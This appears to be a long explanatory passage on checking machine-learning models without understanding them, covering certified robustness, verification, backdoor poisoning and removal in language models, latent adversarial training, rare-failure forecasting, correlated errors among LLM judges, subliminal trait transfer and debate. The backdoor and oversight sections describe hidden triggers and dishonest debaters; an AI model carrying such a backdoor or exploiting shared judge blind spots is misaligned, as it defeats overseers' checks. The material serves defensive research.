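Papers on robust classifiers usually leave out how accurate an ordinary classifier would have been. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, made this comparison for 186 models published up to 2024. The table gives averages for three of the four tests, and its last column compares each model with an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar design:

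| Test and permitted change | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack | Gap to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8 steps | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4 steps | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

About half of the comparisons use a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the same design. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap narrows to 14.0 points.

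The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison correctly classifies 75.28 percent of attacked images and 93.6 percent of normal ones, while the best ordinary classifier scores 99.5 percent on normal images. The 75.28 percent figure comes from a standard set of four attacks, so a better attack could lower it.

Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 73.71 percent accuracy under attack. To estimate how much further the method could go, they trained networks of many sizes on datasets of different sizes and quality, fitted a formula to the results, and extrapolated. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90 percent. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

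The limit comes partly from flaws in the test. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the team's best network got wrong. They judged 727 of them invalid because the picture no longer clearly showed what its label said. In 39 percent of the invalid images, the network and most of the judges gave the same wrong answer. If they got all the other test images right, the three human judges would average 90.46 percent on the full set, close to the predicted limit. Removing the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49 percent.

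The panel was small and not very independent, since its three judges came from the team that built the network. But the result fits the idea that adversarial training removes many of the patterns people can't see. An attacker who wants to fool a network trained this way often has to change something visible, and an overseer has a better chance of understanding the mistakes that remain.

### A guarantee from random noise

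Surviving four attacks doesn't prove that a fifth will fail. A certificate does better, because it guarantees that no alteration within a stated range can change the answer. Randomised smoothing produces certificates for almost any classifier. It adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) states the guarantee, which is that this answer stays the same for every alteration with a Euclidean length of at most *R*. The radius is

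*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, *pA* is the probability of the most common answer and *pB* that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If *σ* is 0.5, *pA* is 0.9 and *pB* is 0.1, the two converted values are 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is about 0.64.

The guarantee works because the noisy copies of an image overlap heavily with the noisy copies of a slightly altered one. An alteration of length 0.64 moves the centre of the noise by 1.28 standard deviations. In the worst case, that produces a tie, lowering the leading answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 and raising the runner-up's from 0.1 to 0.5. Any shorter alteration leaves the leading answer ahead, whatever the network is responding to.

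A radius of 0.64 is fairly small. It allows an evenly spread change of about 3 steps out of 255 in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, or less than half a step in each of the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet picture.

Nobody can calculate *pA* and *pB* exactly for a large network. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes the usual solution, which is to estimate them from a sample of noisy copies and use cautious limits on those estimates in the formula. For example, if 1,000 copies all get the same answer, one can say that *pA* is at least 0.993, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong. With *σ* at 0.5, that gives a radius of 1.23. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius grows only to 1.91. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and a larger radius soon requires many more copies.

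The network also has to learn to cope with noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. With one earlier method, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10.2 percent after ordinary training and 69.8 percent after training on noisy images. Both figures are for a radius of 0.5, the total change allowed across all colour values, which is enough to change a single value by half its range. At a radius of 3.0, certified accuracy after training on noisy images fell to 29.2 percent.

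The new method in that paper reaches 86.1 percent at a total of 0.5 and 81.0 percent at 3.0. It is nearly ten times as fast because it replaces much of the sampling with calculations on a simplified, locally linear version of the network. The higher figures are only as trustworthy as that approximation, so I would not treat them as directly comparable with those from sampling.

### Checking a network exactly

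Another kind of certificate comes from analysing the network's arithmetic. The verifier starts with a range for each input and works out a range for each neuron. If a neuron computes 2*a* − *b*, with *a* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, its total must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class, this proves that the network classifies every input within the starting ranges correctly.

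These ranges are often too wide because they allow combinations of values that can't occur together. The verifier can split the problem into cases, for example by treating a neuron's positive and negative totals separately, but thirty neurons whose sign is undecided can produce about a billion cases. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so tools for large networks usually use an incomplete method, which never certifies a false claim but can fail to prove a true one.

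Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far the tools have come. The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the claim or by finding a counterexample. The runner-up settled 3,108, and its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The networks varied greatly in size:

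| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | about 150,000 |

Parameter counts alone are misleading, because some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers have two or three layers and label only about 60 percent of normal images correctly.

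Classifiers that are easy to verify also tend to be less accurate. For one CIFAR-10 network trained to be verifiable, the winning verifier certified 35.5 percent of test images against changes of 8 steps, and the network classified 57.2 percent of normal images correctly. The best adversarially trained network classifies 75.28 percent of images correctly under the attacks tried and 93.6 percent of normal images, but nobody has proved that its defence will hold against other attacks. On six networks built for smaller changes, the verifier failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 problems within the 1,000 seconds allowed for each.

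Verifiers can have bugs too. One of the top four tools returned 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner returned one such result. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

Language models are harder still. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a claim about every possible text is manageable only if a formal rule can describe the set of texts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds for individual attention layers of GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, but not for the whole model.

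### Changing the data

If a model learned its defect from data, retraining it on different data might remove the defect. In the earlier two-clinic example, 70 percent of patients at one clinic and 30 percent at the other avoid beer, so a network can predict who avoids beer from the look of each X-ray machine's images. Developers can drop randomly chosen patients from the larger group at each clinic until exactly half of those left avoid beer. Differences between the machines then no longer help the network predict. The developers need to know which clinic each X-ray came from, but not what distinguishes the machines' images.

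Balancing the clinics discards 40 percent of the data, and it works only if somebody suspects the clinics. If the real cue is a setting that technicians vary within a clinic, balancing may not remove it. Filtering the images themselves is also imperfect, since networks trained on Ilyas and colleagues' "robustified" photographs were much easier to fool than adversarially trained ones.

Developers can also distil the model into a new one, but the defect may carry over through subliminal learning. Using a student model unrelated to the original reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

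The results are better for defects that an attacker plants through training data. A backdoor is a hidden condition that makes a model misbehave when an input meets it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can plant the condition only through the labels on training examples. It proves that a defender with as many labelled examples from the same source can learn the condition by running the same training, because training must learn the condition from the examples in order to plant it. An attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a condition that is too hard to learn from examples.

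Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. No backdoor both worked reliably and resisted reconstruction. Reconstruction gives the defender a network that recognises triggering inputs, which the defender can use as a filter without describing the condition that triggers the backdoor. But the defender first needs enough examples that set off the backdoor, and an attacker can make those very hard to find.

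### Disturbing the activations

A developer who has no examples of the trigger can try latent adversarial training, which attacks a model's activations instead of its input. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes the procedure. The developer looks for a change to the activations, within a fixed size limit, that pushes the model towards a bad answer, then trains the model to give the good answer despite the change.

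The hope is that an unknown trigger must also act by shifting the model's activations. If it shifts them by a distance of 3 and the model has been trained to resist every shift of up to 4, the trigger should fail, whatever words it contains. In practice, training covers only the shifts its search finds, so this gives reason for optimism but doesn't guarantee that the trigger will fail.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) used targeted latent adversarial training to remove backdoors from language models without knowing the trigger. The paper also cites earlier work in which adversarial training with ordinary prompts instead strengthened a backdoor that made a model behave harmfully when the prompt suggested that the year was 2024.

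More recent work has tried to reduce the computation such training needs and to test it against attackers who adapt. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) searches for attacks on a copy of the model that keeps only the most important neurons. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trained small models to attack each defended model specifically, and reports that its defences made these attacks less successful.

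In the targeted version, developers need to know what a bad answer looks like, but not what causes it. This suits a defect that has a trigger people can't describe but produces obviously bad behaviour. It won't help if developers can't recognise the bad answer.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Kaneko's result doesn't cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect certain planted backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that a defender can sometimes neutralise even these.

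One example is a tax office that buys a model for spotting fraudulent returns. The model is accurate on average, but its maker can get any return approved by changing a small detail, such as how the address is written. The tax office can't tell whether the model has this flaw, but it can avoid relying on the model's answer for the return it is checking by running the model on other returns and working out the answer from those results.

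The idea comes from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding and subtracting on a clock face gives wrong answers for 15 percent of questions, scattered at random. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks for the sum of the two results. All three answers are right at least 55 percent of the time. Repeating this with new values of *u* and taking the most common final answer makes an error very unlikely, even though nobody knows which questions the program gets wrong.

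Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to models that predict numbers. In the simplest case, the true answers lie close to a straight line. If the true rule is 2*x* + 1 and an attacker has corrupted the answer at 3, the defender can query the model at 5 and 8. The model returns 11 and 17, and the line through those points gives the correct value of 7 at 3. The defender repeats this with other points and takes the median of the results, so a few more corrupted answers do no harm.

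With many inputs, the defender picks two random points on a line through the case in question. Each point, taken alone, must look like a random draw from all possible inputs. Otherwise, the attacker could predict which points the defender will query and corrupt those answers too. Picking points evenly along the line does not meet this requirement. In a ball with 20 dimensions, only about one random point in a million lies within half the radius of the centre, but half of the points picked evenly along a radius would.

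The proof needs three conditions:

- **The model is accurate on most inputs.** The defender can check this with a random sample.
- **The true answers follow a simple rule.** The paper covers rules close to a straight line, a polynomial, or a function with a few dominant terms, such as a small decision tree.
- **The attacker controls the model but not the world.** The true answers and the distribution of inputs are outside the attacker's reach.

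For linear rules, the basic method also magnifies errors in proportion to the number of inputs. With ten inputs, the model has to be within 0.005 of the truth on most cases to guarantee an answer within 1 of the truth.

Smoothing can't replace this method because it uses only points near the original, and an attacker who has chosen a target can corrupt all of those points. The repair by Goldwasser and colleagues avoids that problem, but it requires the task to follow a nearly linear rule, and few tasks that need a large neural network do. The repair also doesn't help with a shortcut that affects most inputs, because it relies on the model being right about most of them.

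### Somebody has to say what counts

All these methods avoid describing the defect, but somebody still has to describe what the model should do or which changes it should ignore. The limit of 8 steps, for instance, stands in for a human judgement about which changes shouldn't affect the answer. The 727 invalid images show how the limit can fail as a substitute. A classifier with a perfect certificate for 8 steps would have to keep calling a picture a horse after the attack had turned it into something else.

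The problem is clearer with language. One benchmark in the verification competition concerns questions such as whether a user is talking to a robot. Its designers used software, including a language model, to generate variations on each sentence. They used a second language model to convert the variations to lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. A verifier then has to prove that a small network gives the same answer throughout the box. Even a flawless proof covers only that box, which may leave out paraphrases the software didn't generate, and it doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

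Training a model against one specified kind of change may not protect it against another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studied models that score texts, such as those that rank search results. Training these models against word swaps made them more resistant to such swaps but did not reliably protect them against inserted sentences. Similarly, the Go program KataGo remained vulnerable to new attacks after being trained against known ones.

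The specification is easiest to write when the harm is clear and the inputs are few. The collision-avoidance networks in the competition take five numbers that describe the positions and movements of aircraft, and engineers can state in advance which advice would be dangerous without knowing what any neuron represents. For a chatbot or a medical scan, people can usually recognise harm when they see it, but writing a formula that covers every case is much harder.

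### Do shorter proofs need more understanding?

A guarantee about a model's overall performance is more ambitious than one about small changes to a single image. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied how much understanding such a guarantee requires. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, which the models did correctly 99.92 percent of the time on average.

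The networks do this in a way that people can describe. They pay far more attention to larger numbers, then copy the number they attend to most. Gross and colleagues wrote proofs that used different amounts of this explanation:

| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since it checks every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The network's division into three separate parts | about 34 million | 95.3% |
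| The full explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Checking every input requires no understanding, so a guarantee is possible in principle without it. But checking every input is practical here only because there are fewer than 17 million of them. A shorter proof has to exploit some regularity in the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a good explanation should give a strong guarantee from a short proof.

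The guarantee weakens because the proof has to use the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. If ten parts of a network each have an unexplained error of up to 0.1, the errors might typically add up to about 0.3, because many of them cancel. Without an explanation of why they cancel, the proof has to allow for a total of 1.0. Gross and colleagues found that such allowances could grow to many times the real error, and they suspect there is often no short explanation for why the errors stay small.

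They also had to write these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them automatically from a crosscoder, a dictionary of features that spans several layers of a model. So far the method gives meaningful bounds for single layers but not for a whole model, even a small one that writes children's stories. One source of error is interaction between features at the same neuron, which is closely related to interference. With a crosscoder trained to reduce these interactions, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron retained about 60 percent of the layer's performance, compared with 10 percent for a standard crosscoder.

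Verification can also support explanations. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses verifiers to find small parts of a network that provably agree with the whole network over a continuous range of inputs. An overseer who studies such a part knows which inputs the explanation covers.

Understanding can shorten a proof even if no human has it. A program can use a dictionary entry in a proof when nobody has a label for it, so an unnamed or imperceptible feature is no obstacle in itself. A feature that can't be summarised is a greater problem, because it has no regularity that would shorten the proof. The program then has to check the cases one by one or assume the worst case.

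## Can outcome tests and second opinions from other models replace understanding?

So far, mathematical guarantees about a model's overall performance cover only small networks. For larger ones, an overseer can run the model on many cases and count its mistakes, or have other models check its answers. Neither method requires knowing which features the model uses.

### The argument from medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure how lithium steadies moods. They relied on evidence that the drugs work. Convincing explanations have sometimes misled them. Surgeons favoured radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked about as well.

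One argument is that if doctors can rely on a drug that nobody fully understands, they can also rely on a diagnostic model that has done well in careful tests. Choosing a simpler but less accurate model would mean missing some cases of illness for the sake of an explanation.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks this choice is often unnecessary. In 2019 she argued that people making important decisions should use models simple enough to read, instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. When the data are a table with meaningful columns, such as age and number of previous arrests, simple models are often just as accurate. Readable models are harder to build for photographs, because a single pixel means little by itself, and many of the features that people can't describe come from photographs and scans.

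A readable model can also reveal a mistake that testing would miss. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described how models trained on hospital records had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. This was true in the records, because doctors had sent the asthma patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home would have put asthma patients in danger, and testing the model on more of the same records would have confirmed its prediction.

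One reply is that those records show who dies under the usual care, while the hospital needs to know who would die without it. That is correct, but someone has to notice the difference, which is much easier when the rule about asthma is visible.

Models also differ from drugs in ways that make trials less informative. A pill has the same ingredients in every hospital, but a model's inputs can change when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine. And a diagnosis helps a patient only if a doctor acts on it. Suppose an opaque model detects 95 of 100 tumours and doctors act on 80 percent of its correct warnings, so they treat 76 patients. If a readable model detects only 90 but doctors act on 90 percent of its correct warnings, they treat 81. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of doctors and AI more accurate.

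A trial can account for this by measuring patient outcomes as well as the model's accuracy. The second difference is therefore a reason to run better trials, but it doesn't show that anyone has to understand the model. The first is harder to deal with, because no trial can cover equipment that a hospital hasn't bought yet.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a model handles 3,000 test cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is

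(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.1 percent. A tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1 percent. But if people use the model a million times a day, that still allows about 1,000 failures daily. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the tester would need about 3 million cases without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the model will encounter. KataGo's excellent record against ordinary Go players did not predict how it would do against a program trained to beat it.

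A good average can also hide a group for which the model does badly. If 3 percent of patients have a certain condition, a random sample of 3,000 will include about 90 of them. Even with no failures among those 90, the failure rate for that group could be as high as 3.3 percent. Testers can collect more cases from the group only if they have thought of it and can tell who belongs to it. Researchers chose to compare certain groups of patients, and that is how they discovered that X-ray networks missed disease more often in some of them.

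Software can look for groups that nobody has thought of. A typical search works like this:

1. Run the model on cases with known answers and mark its errors.
2. Use a second network to turn each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases get similar lists.
3. Group similar cases and look for groups with an unusually high error rate.
4. Test the worst groups again on new cases.

The last step matters because a search through many groups will find some with high error rates by chance. If a model is wrong 5 percent of the time on every kind of case and the software examines 1,000 separate groups of 100 cases, at least one group will probably contain 13 or more errors.

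In 2022 Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues tested a tool of this kind, called Domino, on 1,235 groups where they knew a model did badly. It correctly identified 36 percent of them. That is far from reliable, but the method has an advantage for defects that people can't describe, because a group doesn't need a name. A hospital could send every scan that resembles the group to a radiologist without knowing what those scans have in common. But if the second network doesn't respond to what the cases share, such as a faint pattern, the software will scatter them among the others.

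### Estimating failures too rare to see

Testers can estimate the risk of rare failures even from cases where the model doesn't fail. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a request that gets a safe answer once may still have a small chance of getting a dangerous one the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely each test query was to produce a particular bad output, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. It then used the riskiest queries in a small test to predict how risky the worst query in a much larger set would be.

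Each query has some probability of producing a bad output. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that this probability reaches or exceeds for only one query in *n*. Jones and colleagues assume that −log *Q*(*n*) shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. For example, suppose *Q* is *e*⁻¹⁶, or about one in 9 million, at *n* = 100, and *e*⁻⁸, or about one in 3,000, at *n* = 1,000. Here −log *Q* halves from 16 to 8, so the forecast for *Q* is *e*⁻⁴, or 1.8 percent, at *n* = 10,000 and *e*⁻², or 13.5 percent, at *n* = 100,000.

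When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the test sizes they tried, the figure was 72 percent, and about a third of the forecasts were too low.

These forecasts don't require anyone to know why a query is risky, but someone has to specify the bad output in advance. They also depend on future queries resembling the test queries. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. A hidden trigger could easily defeat the method, because if the model misbehaves only when a query contains one exact phrase, the other queries may show no trend leading up to it.

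Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate the probabilities of still rarer events, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. In each case, the event was a model with one to four layers choosing a particular next token after a random input. They found the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would usually not produce the event even once.

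Importance sampling tests a model on inputs chosen because they are likely to cause a failure, then corrects for that choice. Suppose a model fails whenever two particular words appear together, and only then, and each word independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of appearing. The true failure rate is one in a million. If a tester independently includes each word half the time, a quarter of the inputs will cause a failure. Each failure is then weighted by (0.001 ÷ 0.5)², or four millionths, because such inputs are much rarer in real use. A quarter of four millionths is one millionth, which matches the true rate.

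The other approach does not need an input that causes the failure. Wu and Hilton split each recorded activation into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. They then calculated how many of these would produce the event. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling.

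Even so, the second approach may be more useful for a trigger that nobody can find. Wu and Hilton compare the problem to a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work out which input gives a chosen output. But we can still easily estimate the probability of that output by treating the function's outputs as random.

Recombining activations assumes that the two parts are independent, which they may not be. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this approach tends to overestimate rare events, while searches for suitable inputs often find none and give an estimate of zero. Their method instead breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, if one activation in ten gets past each of six stages, the final event has a probability of one in a million. When they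 penalised overestimates and underestimates equally, their method was more accurate than recombination in two of the three models and about as accurate in the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination could score better, so a cautious overseer might prefer it.

All this work on very rare events uses small models, random inputs and single-token outputs, whereas the failures people worry about usually involve long answers or plans. Someone also has to define the failure precisely enough for a computer to detect it. For faulty code, Wu and Hilton suggest counting code as faulty if GPT-4 classifies it as buggy, but the estimate would then depend on which bugs GPT-4 misses.

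### How independent are second opinions?

Two checkers that each miss 10 percent of failures would together miss only 1 percent if their errors were independent. But if the second checker misses 60 percent of what the first one missed, 6 percent get past both. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula. If the checkers' error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both get wrong is

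*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With both error rates at 10 percent, a shared error rate of 6 percent means a correlation of about 0.56.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. On 400 pairs, the models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

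The problem seems to get worse as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 language models on multiple-choice questions. Their measure builds on a simpler one:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. A pair with the same accuracy that matches on 91 percent scores 0.5, because 91 is halfway between 82 and 100. Goel and colleagues' version of this score also accounts for which wrong answers the models favour and how strongly. More capable models had higher scores, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models agree more often when both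 are wrong.

Question difficulty seems to explain little of the overlap in stronger models' errors, even though models that make fewer easy mistakes could be expected to fail on the same hard questions. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for each item's difficulty for smaller models, the correlation between leading models barely changed on one dataset and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other.

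Adding more judges brings diminishing returns. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ*, the equivalent number of independent judges is roughly

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation on one dataset was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth only about 2.2 independent ones. However many similar judges joined them, the total could not exceed 2.6. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also tried majority voting, with 15 models:

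| Panel and task | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Nine judges, sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Nine judges, sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Nine judges, choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Fifteen models, Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |

In the legal test, at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

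The comparison slightly understates the value of voting, since an overseer may not know in advance which model is best. Kohli also counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and those people sometimes disagreed a lot, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. Still, an overseer shouldn't treat a panel's unanimous answer as proof that the answer is right. On the first dataset, Kohli's nine judges were right on 90.9 percent of the items they agreed on, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99 percent.

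### Choosing a different kind of checker

A checker from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of 15 open models to predict whether a statement was true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

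Strong and weak models make more independent errors. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were wrong about a third of the time, and a panel of 11 models that included them scored 91.5 percent, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models alone. A weak checker may therefore be more useful for raising questions than for voting, though many of its objections will be mistaken.

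The choice of judge can also affect which model looks best. Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test.

Overseers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about two statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Suppose two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 such pairs. In six of those 10 they also both accept the true statement, and in the other four they both reject it. The contradiction exposes the six shared errors, but the other four look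 the same as agreement on the right answer. A model trained to avoid contradictions will mostly make this second kind of error.

These studies use ordinary questions, so their correlations may not apply to defects that people can't describe. As with adversarial examples, a second network is more likely to share an error that comes from the data than one that comes from the first network's weights.

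### A trait that travels through scores

Developers also use judge models in training. A student model writes several answers, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found that subliminal learning can also happen through these scores alone, without any text from a teacher.

In one version, the student wrote lists of numbers such as 4.27. The judge was usually a copy of the student with an added preference, such as for sloths. It scored each list by the probability it assigned to that list, and the student learned from the relative scores of its eight attempts at each prompt. The student never received any text the judge had written. Kim and Choi trained a second student in the same way with a judge that preferred another animal, then compared the two students after 80 training steps.

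The researchers planned 48 combinations of model, animals, type of text and way of giving the judge its preference. In 17 of them, the student's preference moved detectably towards the judge's animal. When they trained both students on the average of the two judges' scores, the difference between the students disappeared.

The number lists carried the preference because mentioning an animal in the judge's instructions made the judge favour slightly larger or smaller numbers. Learning to write such numbers changed the student's weights, and in some cases this also changed its preference between the animals.

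The effects were small. A fairly typical one changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7 percent, and only two combinations showed any sign of changing which animal the student named in its answers. A judge that preferred harsh answers also made one student's description of its own manner harsher. But in two of 12 tests of this kind of disposition, the student moved away from the judge's preference.

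Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family or was a larger model. Their students had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and many developers use written grades instead of probabilities, so the size of the risk in commercial training is unknown. A developer can reduce the risk by choosing an unrelated judge, which may also give a slightly more independent opinion.

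### Letting models argue

A person who can't judge a whole answer may still be able to judge one step of it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner. Suppose one model claims that a 10,000-line program is safe, and its opponent replies that line 4,210 sends users' passwords to a stranger. The person has to understand only that line, not the whole program.

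Irving and colleagues tested debate on handwritten digits, with a simple classifier as the judge. The judge saw only six pixels of each image. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 percent when two opponents took turns choosing pixels to support their answers.

Debate works less well if nobody can find the flaw in an argument, a problem Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. A dishonest debater can support a false conclusion with 1,000 plausible steps. At least one must be wrong, but an honest opponent may not know which. If only one is wrong, a random guess has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding it. The judge can't reject every long argument, because some true conclusions need long arguments.

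In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a version of debate in which one model breaks its claim into steps and the other only has to estimate how likely each step is to be true. They proved that honest debaters can win under certain conditions. One is that the conclusion must not depend on very small changes in those estimates, and it isn't clear how many real arguments meet it.

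Experiments on debate between language models have had mixed results. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories that only the debaters had read. Debate raised accuracy from 60 to 88 percent for human judges and from 48 to 76 percent when weaker language models were the judges. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks with language models as judges. Debate clearly helped when only the debaters had the text, but its benefits were inconsistent on other tasks.

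Withholding a story from a judge is different from asking about something the judge has no concept for. Debate can help with an illegible feature only if it ends in a claim the judge can check. For example, a debater might claim that a classifier will stop calling a picture a frog if someone crops it slightly. A person can test that even if they can't see the pattern responsible.

An AI critic is a simpler version of the same idea. It points out problems in another model's work, and a person decides whether they are real. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained critics to find bugs in code written by a language model. Reviewers preferred the critics' comments to those of human programmers in 63 percent of cases with naturally occurring bugs. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, though people working with a critic did this less often than the critic alone. Neither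 a critic nor a debater will point out a problem that falls in a blind spot it shares with the other model.

### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, combines testing with a limited demand for understanding. High-risk systems must be appropriately accurate and robust, and Article 14 requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's relevant abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The article doesn't require them to know which internal features produced an answer. It requires a second human opinion in one case, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face. Two competent people must then generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

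Under a 2016 US law, software that advises doctors can be exempt from classification and regulation as a medical device if the doctors can independently review the basis for its advice. Software that analyses medical images isn't exempt, however well its maker can explain it.

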